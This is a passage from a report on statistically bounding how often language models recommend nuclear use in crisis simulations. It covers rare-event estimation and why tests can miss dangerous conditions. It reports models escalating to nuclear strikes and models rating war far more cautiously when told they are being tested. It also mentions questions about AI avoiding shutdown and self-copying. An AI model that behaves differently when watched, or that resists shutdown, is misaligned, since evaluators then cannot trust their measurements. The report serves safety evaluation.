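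But Payne did not play the same scenario with and without a deadline. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, such as one about a regime's survival, and Payne concedes that the effects of deadline and scenario can't be fully separated. GPT-5.2's opponents also differed, since it faced Gemini in five of its eight deadline games but only one of its open-ended games. Payne still attributes the change mainly to the deadlines, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios, and recommends testing models under different time pressures. The effect may also be specific to GPT-5.2. The median of the highest levels it reached rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, while Claude's stayed at about 850.

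The benchmark varied the state that the model advises. Its published comparisons combine nuclear threats with nuclear use, so they mostly reflect threats. Averaged over the eight models, the combined rate was 9.6% for the United States, 19.9% for Pakistan and 31.1% for North Korea. For GLM-4.7, it rose from 12.6% for the United States to 55.0% for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues do not call these differences biases, because some may be sensible. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Whatever their cause, the differences mean that a bound on GLM-4.7's combined rate from American scenarios would be far too low for North Korean ones.

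Sentences that made the crisis sound graver had smaller effects. The benchmark's added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a strategic nuclear strike together raised the combined rate from 15.8% to 24.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 12.8% to 17.0% for GPT-5.2, and from 20.9% to 25.0% for GLM. The other five models showed no clear change. The version that mentioned a tactical strike had a clear effect only on DeepSeek. The sentence about survival never appeared alone, so its separate effect is unknown. Wording can still have a large effect, since Touchent's sentence about the language of reasoning changed a launch rate by 53 percentage points without mentioning nuclear weapons.

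### Telling a model that it is being tested

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, as a country's leader, to start a full-scale war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than any model in the three nuclear studies. The prompt described five features of the war, such as its chance of success and the number of civilian victims, each as low or high, and each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Each model then repeated the ratings with one sentence added at the start of the prompt: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

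The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for all 20 models. It also changed what influenced the ratings most, from the chance of success for 17 models without the sentence to civilian victims for 12 models with it. The most extreme case was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose average fell from 26.8 to 0.06. A tester who saw only its 320 ratings with the sentence would see almost perfect restraint, even though the model was fairly willing to fight without any mention of a test.

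Chupilkin measured ratings rather than decisions, and did not measure nuclear choices. The sentence was also unusually blunt, and its effect doesn't show that any model was being deceptive. The experiment still gives a reason to distrust a count of zero nuclear choices when the scenario looks like a test. A test could also overstate the rate. Touchent told the models that they were playing an academic game, and a model might launch more freely in a game than in what it takes to be a real crisis. None of these studies measured how often a model recommends a strike when nothing in the prompt suggests a test or a game.

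### A rare condition with a high rate

Testers cannot try every language, instruction and deadline, so they need to know how much an untested condition could matter. Suppose that one in 1,000 real uses falls in a condition where the model's launch rate is 90%. The overall rate is

p = (1 − w) p₁ + w p₂,

where w is the share of uses in that condition, p₂ is the launch rate there, and p₁ is the rate everywhere else. If p₁ is zero, the overall rate is 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.09%, which is about one launch in 1,100 uses.

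Now suppose the tester has a clean record as long as Claude's in the benchmark, all of it from outside the dangerous condition. This record bounds p₁ at 0.01%, but the overall rate could be 0.10%, ten times the bound. Collecting ten times as many clean runs outside the condition would lower the bound on p₁ to 0.001%, yet the overall rate would still be at least 0.09%. The ministry in the earlier example, which asks 10,000 questions a year and can tolerate one recommendation of nuclear use per decade, would get nine such recommendations a year. It would meet its target only if the dangerous condition made up no more than one in 90,000 uses.

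A random sample of real uses would give a valid bound, because it would include the condition in proportion to how often it occurs, but it would be slow to find the condition. The chance of seeing no launches in 299 random uses is 76%, and the tester needs 3,328 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A tester who suspects the condition and tests it directly has a 99% chance of seeing a launch within two runs. Testing suspected conditions separately and then weighting the results by how common each condition is would therefore be far more efficient.

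If condition k has a share wₖ of real uses and an upper bound uₖ, the overall rate satisfies

p ≤ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₀,

provided that all the bounds hold at once, which the Bonferroni correction can ensure. The last term, w₀, is the share of uses in conditions that nobody tested. It enters in full because the launch rate there could be 100%. Without further assumptions, a tester who wants to certify an overall rate below one in 1,000 must therefore show that untested conditions account for less than one in 1,000 uses. No number of runs in the tested conditions can replace that evidence.

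The shares can also change when they matter most. An agency can estimate them from its past questions, but most of those will come from quiet periods. If the dangerous condition is a deadline combined with an order to win, it might account for one question in 1,000 in an ordinary year and half of all questions during a war. The overall rate would then rise from 0.09% to 45% without any change in the model. Separate bounds for each condition, unlike a single average, would remain usable.

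### What the simulations are worth

Researchers disagree about what we can learn when language models play out nuclear crises. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a category error to treat games between models as wargaming. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgment under pressure, so replacing the people removes what the game is meant to study. They think these games provide data about language models but little evidence about how a nuclear war between human-led states would unfold.

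This objection barely weakens a bound on a model's own rate, because the tester wants data about the model. Panda and Reddie accept that the games can serve that purpose, but they warn against reading too much into behavior in highly stylized settings. They attribute the escalation to the models' training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat, and governments' public statements exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on adversaries believing the threat.

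League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect instead that escalation comes more from the objectives a game sets than from the models. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they had models play a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. In the first version, the sides chose their own aims and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the sides again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

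They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot settle the matter. Their game differed from Payne's in having free moves and self-chosen aims, and they do not know which difference explains the peaceful outcomes. They propose an experiment that would keep the model and scenario fixed and vary the two features separately over a few hundred runs. With 300 runs split equally among the four combinations, each type of aim and each type of move would get 150 runs. If none of the 150 runs with self-chosen aims ended in a nuclear choice, the upper bound on the average rate in those runs would be 2.0%.

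Neither explanation can be complete. Training on strategic writing doesn't by itself explain why GPT-5.2 almost never chose nuclear use in one study and almost always launched in another. Objectives don't explain the differences between models in Touchent's results, because every model there was told to win, yet in the English version of the dominant scenario GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. The rate seems to depend on the combination of model and situation. If so, a tester cannot predict the rate for a particular pair by measuring the model and the scenario separately.

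League and Dawson also explain why repeating a simulation does not remove a model's bias. They compare the bias to a butcher's thumb on a scale, which makes every weighing too heavy by the same amount. A thousand runs of one setup measure the rate in that setup precisely, but they do not show how far it is from the rate in another. If none of the runs produces a nuclear choice, more runs narrow the confidence interval around zero but do not reduce the error from testing the wrong scenarios.

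Payne argues that simulation is a powerful tool for strategic analysis if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. League and Dawson point out that this is difficult for nuclear war, because nobody has data on how leaders behave at the top of the escalation ladder. Bounding a model's recommendations requires an easier comparison, between its answers in the test and its answers in use. An agency can save the questions its staff ask, rerun them many times, and add deadlines or objectives that a crisis might bring. A real crisis may still differ from any the agency imagined.

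Whether a bound holds elsewhere also depends on the test's format. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, define wargames as simulations of conflict in which the participants' decisions influence future events. Payne's games fit that definition, but Touchent's final move and the benchmark's questions do not, because the model's answer has no effect on later events. A bound from single questions therefore leaves out any danger that builds up through a model's own earlier advice. Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice format does not approximate real use, because it offers no way to consult allies, signal in private or ask for more information.

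More realistic scenarios might narrow the gap between simulations and real crises. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the London defense institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract simulations reveal little about real escalation. Keay gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises, then runs specific conflicts hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these runs, nuclear weapons tend to appear when a side is about to lose the conventional war in a region, well before its survival is in doubt. Keay presents the results as a map of possible routes to nuclear use, not as predictions.

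Simulations are better suited to finding inputs that lead a model to launch than to ruling them out. One launch proves that some combination of inputs can produce it, and the tester can then measure the launch rate for that combination and ask how often real users might create it. A test with no launches gives no comparable information about combinations that nobody tried. Payne's tournament, for example, had only 14 player-games per model, too few for a useful upper bound on strategic war, but it revealed a change in GPT-5.2's behavior that open-ended games alone would probably have missed.

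### When the model changes

A bound also applies only to the system tested. The results in which Claude made no or almost no nuclear choices come from different models: Sonnet 4 in Payne's games, Sonnet 4.5 in the benchmark, and Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 in Touchent's simulations. Combining them therefore doesn't give a stronger bound on "Claude". Training can change the rate greatly even when the underlying model stays the same, as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base showed in the simulations by Rivera and colleagues.

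Chupilkin warns that companies can change a model without notice and keep its name, and therefore stored the model identifier, provider and time with every answer. Jensen and colleagues published the exact version names they used. The name for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a date, but the name for GPT-5.2 does not, which makes it harder to confirm later that a system is the one they tested. League and Dawson suggest running models on local computers, where nobody can update them during a study. But the most advanced models, which officials may prefer, are often available only through their developers.

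Changing the system prompt can matter as much as changing the model, as Touchent's added sentence shows. Jensen and colleagues say that anyone who deploys a model with its own instructions, documents and tools should test that whole system separately. Launch rates might also differ at a higher level of reasoning effort, since Touchent set the models that reason before answering to a low level, partly to save money.

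Strictly speaking, the tester must start again after every change to the model. Certifying a rate below 0.01% takes 29,956 clean runs, so a developer that updates its model every month would need about 360,000 a year. A tester who believes that the new version resembles the old one can use the prior to count each old run as a fraction of a new one. If each of Claude's 29,580 benchmark responses counts as one-hundredth of a new run, they add up to about 296 runs, and the uniform prior gives an upper bound of 1.0% before any new testing. The tester has to justify the choice of one-hundredth with evidence from outside the old runs.

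Behavior that is more common than nuclear use, such as threatening it, can give an early warning that a model has changed. Claude threatened nuclear force in about 10% of benchmark responses. If an update doubled that rate, about 200 independent runs of each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if neither version used nuclear weapons in any run. A change in the threat rate would be a good reason to stop relying on the old bound, though the bound could also fail without one.

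## Estimating rates too small to observe by repeated runs

Certifying a rate below one in a million by counting takes about 3 million runs without a nuclear choice. Statisticians have ways to estimate such rates from far fewer runs, and since 2024 researchers have adapted several of them to language models. Each method needs fewer runs because it assumes something about the runs the tester has not seen. The estimates can be very precise when that assumption holds, but the methods hardly improve the bound a tester can guarantee without it.

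### Reading the probability of the answer

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) according to probabilities. If the answer is a single letter or number, a tester can read the probability of the nuclear option instead of waiting for the model to choose it. The tester needs a provider that exposes token probabilities or a model they can run locally.

Many models write out their reasoning first, and the probability of each answer then depends on that reasoning. Let q(r) be the probability of the nuclear option after the reasoning trace r. The true rate is the average of q(r) over all the traces that the model could write, so the tester samples n traces and calculates

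p̂ = [q(r₁) + q(r₂) + … + q(rₙ)] / n.

Over many repetitions, this estimate averages to the true rate. It never varies more than the observed share of nuclear choices does, because it removes the randomness of the final pick.

Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the tester samples 30 traces. Counting nuclear choices gives an estimate of zero 97% of the time and at least 3.3% otherwise. If the model's probability of choosing the nuclear option is spread evenly between 0.05% and 0.15% across traces, the average of the 30 probabilities will lie between 0.09% and 0.11% about 95% of the time. Counting would take about 360,000 runs to be that precise.

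The same rate can also come from a few unusual traces.

| How the 0.1% arises | Usual count in 30 runs | Usual average of 30 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Every trace gives between 0.05% and 0.15% | 0 | 0.09% to 0.11% |
| One trace in 1,000 gives 90%, the rest 0.01% | 0 | 0.01% |
| One trace in 1,000 gives 100%, the rest zero | 0 | 0% |

In the second row, 97% of testers would see 30 identical readings of 0.01%. The true rate is ten times higher, but they might think they had measured it precisely.

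After 30 traces, up to 9.5% of the model's traces could still be of a kind the tester has not seen, and the readings cannot rule out that all of those would lead to a strike. An upper bound that holds for every possible mix of traces therefore cannot be below 9.5%, which is also the bound from 30 clean runs. A smaller upper bound requires assuming a ceiling on q(r). For example, if no trace could raise the probability of the nuclear option above 5%, the bound would fall to about 0.5%.

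Practical details can also make the measured probability wrong or unavailable. Touchent's launch option is the number 10, and if a model writes this as two tokens, the tester needs the probability of a 1 followed by a 0. If the sampling software discards unlikely tokens, the tester needs the probabilities after that step. A provider that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens may leave out the nuclear option.

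A similar method works for events that can happen at any point in a run. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often GPT-2, a small model, produces a given token in a 50-token text. The method adds up the token's probability at each step until the token first appears, so every run contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears. For the rarest tokens, with rates below one in 100 million, the estimated standard error was 0.74% of the rate. In a crisis game, the tester would add up the probability of a nuclear option on each turn until the first nuclear choice.

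The advantage shrinks when one rare event has to come before another. Yang and colleagues had this problem with events that required several tokens, because a run gives no information about the last token until the earlier ones have appeared. If a strategic strike can only follow tactical use, and tactical use is rare, most games contribute nothing to the estimate.

### Splitting a game into stages

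For such events, a tester can estimate each step separately:

P(strategic use) = P(tactical use) × P(strategic use after tactical use).

The tester plays many games, saves the state of each one that reaches tactical use, and starts new runs from the saved states. The following numbers are invented.

| Stage | Runs | Events | Estimate | Upper bound at 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of game to tactical use | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 3.07% |
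| Tactical to strategic use | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 3.07% |

The product of the estimates is 0.04%, or one game in 2,500, and the product of the upper bounds is 0.094%. Each upper bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so their product is a 95% upper bound.

Relative errors combine by adding their squares. If a and b are the two estimated probabilities, from n₁ and n₂ runs, then

(relative standard error)² ≈ (1 − a)/(n₁a) + (1 − b)/(n₂b).

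The estimate for each stage has a relative error of 22%, which gives their product a relative error of 31%. Counting strategic strikes in whole games would take about 25,500 games to match that precision.

This calculation treats the 1,000 restarts as independent, but they come from only 20 saved states. If the correlation between restarts from the same state is 0.1, the design effect is 5.9 and the relative error of the product rises to 58%. The problem is worse when the second stage has no events. If the restarts were independent, the 95% bound would be 0.011%, far below the 0.15% from 2,000 whole games with no events. If restarts from the same state always end the same way, there are effectively only 20 trials, and the bound is 0.52%. The remedy is to play more games from the start, which takes the most computation.

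Staging also needs a milestone that is itself fairly rare. In Payne's tournament, Claude usually crossed the tactical threshold and often went on to a strategic threat. Nearly all the rarity is therefore in the last step, and splitting the game at either earlier point would save few runs.

Some testers write the intermediate states themselves instead of saving ones that the model has reached. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with two Gemini models, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyzed the resulting record of ten failures at each of four milestones. From these 40 short runs, Phuong and colleagues calculated a 97.5% Bayesian upper bound of one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. Forty failures at the complete task would lower the bound only to 8.8% at the same confidence level.

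The difference comes from multiplying the stages' rates, which can give a badly wrong estimate when the stages share a cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample that carries over to crisis games. Suppose 1% of games start with some fixed feature, such as a phrase in the prompt, that makes the model escalate at every stage, and the model never escalates without it. Tests of two stages from fresh states would each show escalation 1% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives one in 10,000. The true rate is one in 100, because the games that escalate at the first stage are the same ones that escalate at the second. Restarting from states that the model reached avoids this error if each saved state keeps the phrase.

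In practice, the estimates have often been too low, which is the dangerous direction. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that multiplying milestone results underestimated the true success rate on many real-world tasks.

The same idea can work inside a single response. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses a batch of half-written responses at intervals and sorts them into groups. It copies responses in thinly populated groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but its precision depends heavily on which grouping is used. For one story prompt, a small model wrote a toxic continuation about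 once in 80,000 attempts. Grouping first by the model's internal activity and later by toxicity made the method about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by toxicity throughout made it less than half as efficient as plain sampling, because the opening words of a story are weak evidence of how it will end. Random grouping made it about a fifth as efficient as plain sampling.

### Importance sampling

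Another approach is to sample more often where nuclear choices are likely and then correct for having done so. If p(y) is the normal probability of run y, q(y) is its probability under the altered sampling, and z is 1 for a nuclear choice and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p̂ = [w(y₁)z₁ + … + w(yₙ)zₙ] / n, where w(y) = p(y)/q(y).

The weight w makes a run count for less if the altered sampling made it more likely. The estimate is unbiased as long as every possible nuclear choice can still occur under that sampling.

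The simplest version alters the mix of conditions. Suppose one real use in 1,000 involves a deadline, and the tester includes a deadline in half of 1,000 test runs. Each deadline run has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each ordinary run has a weight of 1.998. If 450 deadline runs and no ordinary runs end in a launch, the estimate is 450 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.09%. A single launch in an ordinary run would add 0.2 percentage points, more than tripling the estimate. The estimate therefore depends on ordinary use being as safe as the test runs suggest, and 500 ordinary runs without a launch are still consistent with a launch rate of 0.6%.

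A tester can also alter the model to make harmful answers more common, then reweight the results to correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by changing the internal activity of five safety-trained models. This method, called importance sampling, matched estimates from repeated sampling of the unaltered models with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Their experiments also show that one harmless answer is weak evidence that a model will always answer safely. When they took one answer per request by always picking the likeliest token, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

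The weights become a problem in long texts because the weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. A ratio of 1.05 at every token multiplies to about 17,000 over 200 tokens, and a reasoning trace can be far longer. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations with several turns, but they did not test either.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that accurate estimates take about e^D samples, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the altered sampling is from the distribution it should imitate. A divergence of 10 requires about 22,000 samples, and a divergence of 20 requires about 485 million. For a rare event, the distribution to imitate is that of the runs in which the event occurs, as *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large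 Deviations* (2025) notes. If the tester leaves the sampling unaltered, e^D is exactly 1/p, the average number of ordinary runs needed to see one event.

Too few samples usually give an estimate that is too low. Suppose a model chooses a strike in 0.1% of runs, giving a familiar argument in 0.01% and an unexpected one in 0.09%. The altered model produces the familiar argument often but the unexpected one only once in 100,000 runs. In 99% of tests with 1,000 runs, the unexpected argument never appears, and the estimate is about 0.01%, ten times too low, even though the weights look stable. In the other 1%, it appears with a weight of 90 and pushes the estimate to about 9%. The average over all tests is correct. Yang and colleagues warn that stable weights in a sample cannot show that the altered model covers ways of reaching the event that the sample missed.

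This also limits the bound a tester can report after seeing no events. If no nuclear response can have a weight above W, n runs of the altered model without an event give an upper bound of about 3W/n. Drawing half the runs from the original model ensures that W is at most 2, but the resulting bound of about 6/n is worse than the 3/n from plain counting. To get below 3/n, the tester must know that the alteration makes every route to a nuclear choice more likely, which they can't learn from runs without events.

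Yang and colleagues estimate the lowest rates by retraining a copy of the model to favor the event while penalizing departures from the original. For tokens with rates between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as counting, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for GPT-2 events below one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 15. The gains were much smaller for more complex events. When three words had to appear in any order, the largest gain was a factor of 11, and for the more common combinations the method was less efficient than counting once training was included. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) search for rare texts without retraining the model, but in Yang and colleagues' comparison their method found no examples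 of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

### Extrapolating beyond the tested prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies this problem in very small models, with one to four layers. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice on random inputs. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and then limited each estimation method to 65,536 inputs.

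One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. Another extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The best extrapolation method splits each internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It can estimate the rate of an output nobody has seen, but only by assuming the two parts are independent. Both groups beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

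Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticize the comparison because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. They also dropped the independence assumption and used a method that moves in stages through the model's internal states toward the event. This method was less biased than the recombination method, which tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. But when they penalized underestimates heavily, the recombination method could score better because of that bias. Someone certifying a nuclear adviser would probably also accept overestimates to avoid underestimates.

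Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from prompts instead. They start from the probability p that a given prompt produces the unwanted behavior, which varies from prompt to prompt. Most of the danger in a large deployment often comes from the few prompts with the highest p, and a small test is unlikely to include them. To predict how high p will go, they convert it to a score,

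s = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that among the riskiest prompts the share S with a score above s follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S = as + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n prompts.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest probability, written as a power of ten, by a constant proportion. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If this continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

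Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. For most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to measure but doesn't count other wordings of the same instructions.

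In another of their experiments, which is closer to the nuclear benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under system prompts for many different jobs. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

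The method assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, so its estimates don't cover prompts with a new language or deadline. It also needs probabilities above zero. If p is zero, the score is minus infinity and no line can be fitted. When Jones and colleagues estimated p by repeated sampling, they drew 100 answers per prompt, and 500 if fewer than ten prompts had shown the behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no nuclear choice in five runs of each benchmark prompt, so sampling would put p at zero for every prompt and the method couldn't be applied. Even with token probabilities, the ten riskiest of the 5,916 prompts might all come from one or two of the 76 scenarios, and the line would then describe only those scenarios.

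Importance sampling can estimate the missing probabilities. Angell and colleagues estimated p for 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, then used a random 30% of the results to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were close, but versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups. Predicting the worst of a set of entirely new requests would be harder. The rewordings also changed p enormously. For one request about demeaning people because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%.

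### Trying these methods on nuclear choices

These experiments covered toxic stories, harmful requests, dangerous substances, power-seeking and the appearance of particular words, but none measured nuclear choices. The three nuclear studies of 2026 all counted decisions.

The benchmark of Jensen and colleagues would make a good first test of these methods, because some of its rates are low but still large enough to check by counting. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose nuclear use in about 220 responses, or 0.75%, and anyone can download the model and read its output probabilities. A researcher could use each method to estimate that rate from a few hundred runs, then compare the estimates with the full count. The most informative prompts would be those where DeepSeek made no nuclear choice in five runs, because if a method estimates a rate near zero for all of them, the researcher can check this by running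 those prompts a few thousand more times.

A method that worked on DeepSeek might not work on Claude, because Claude's nuclear choices, if it makes any, may come from different reasoning. Outsiders can't alter Claude's internal activity or retrain a copy, so Anthropic would have to run those tests itself or give an evaluator access.
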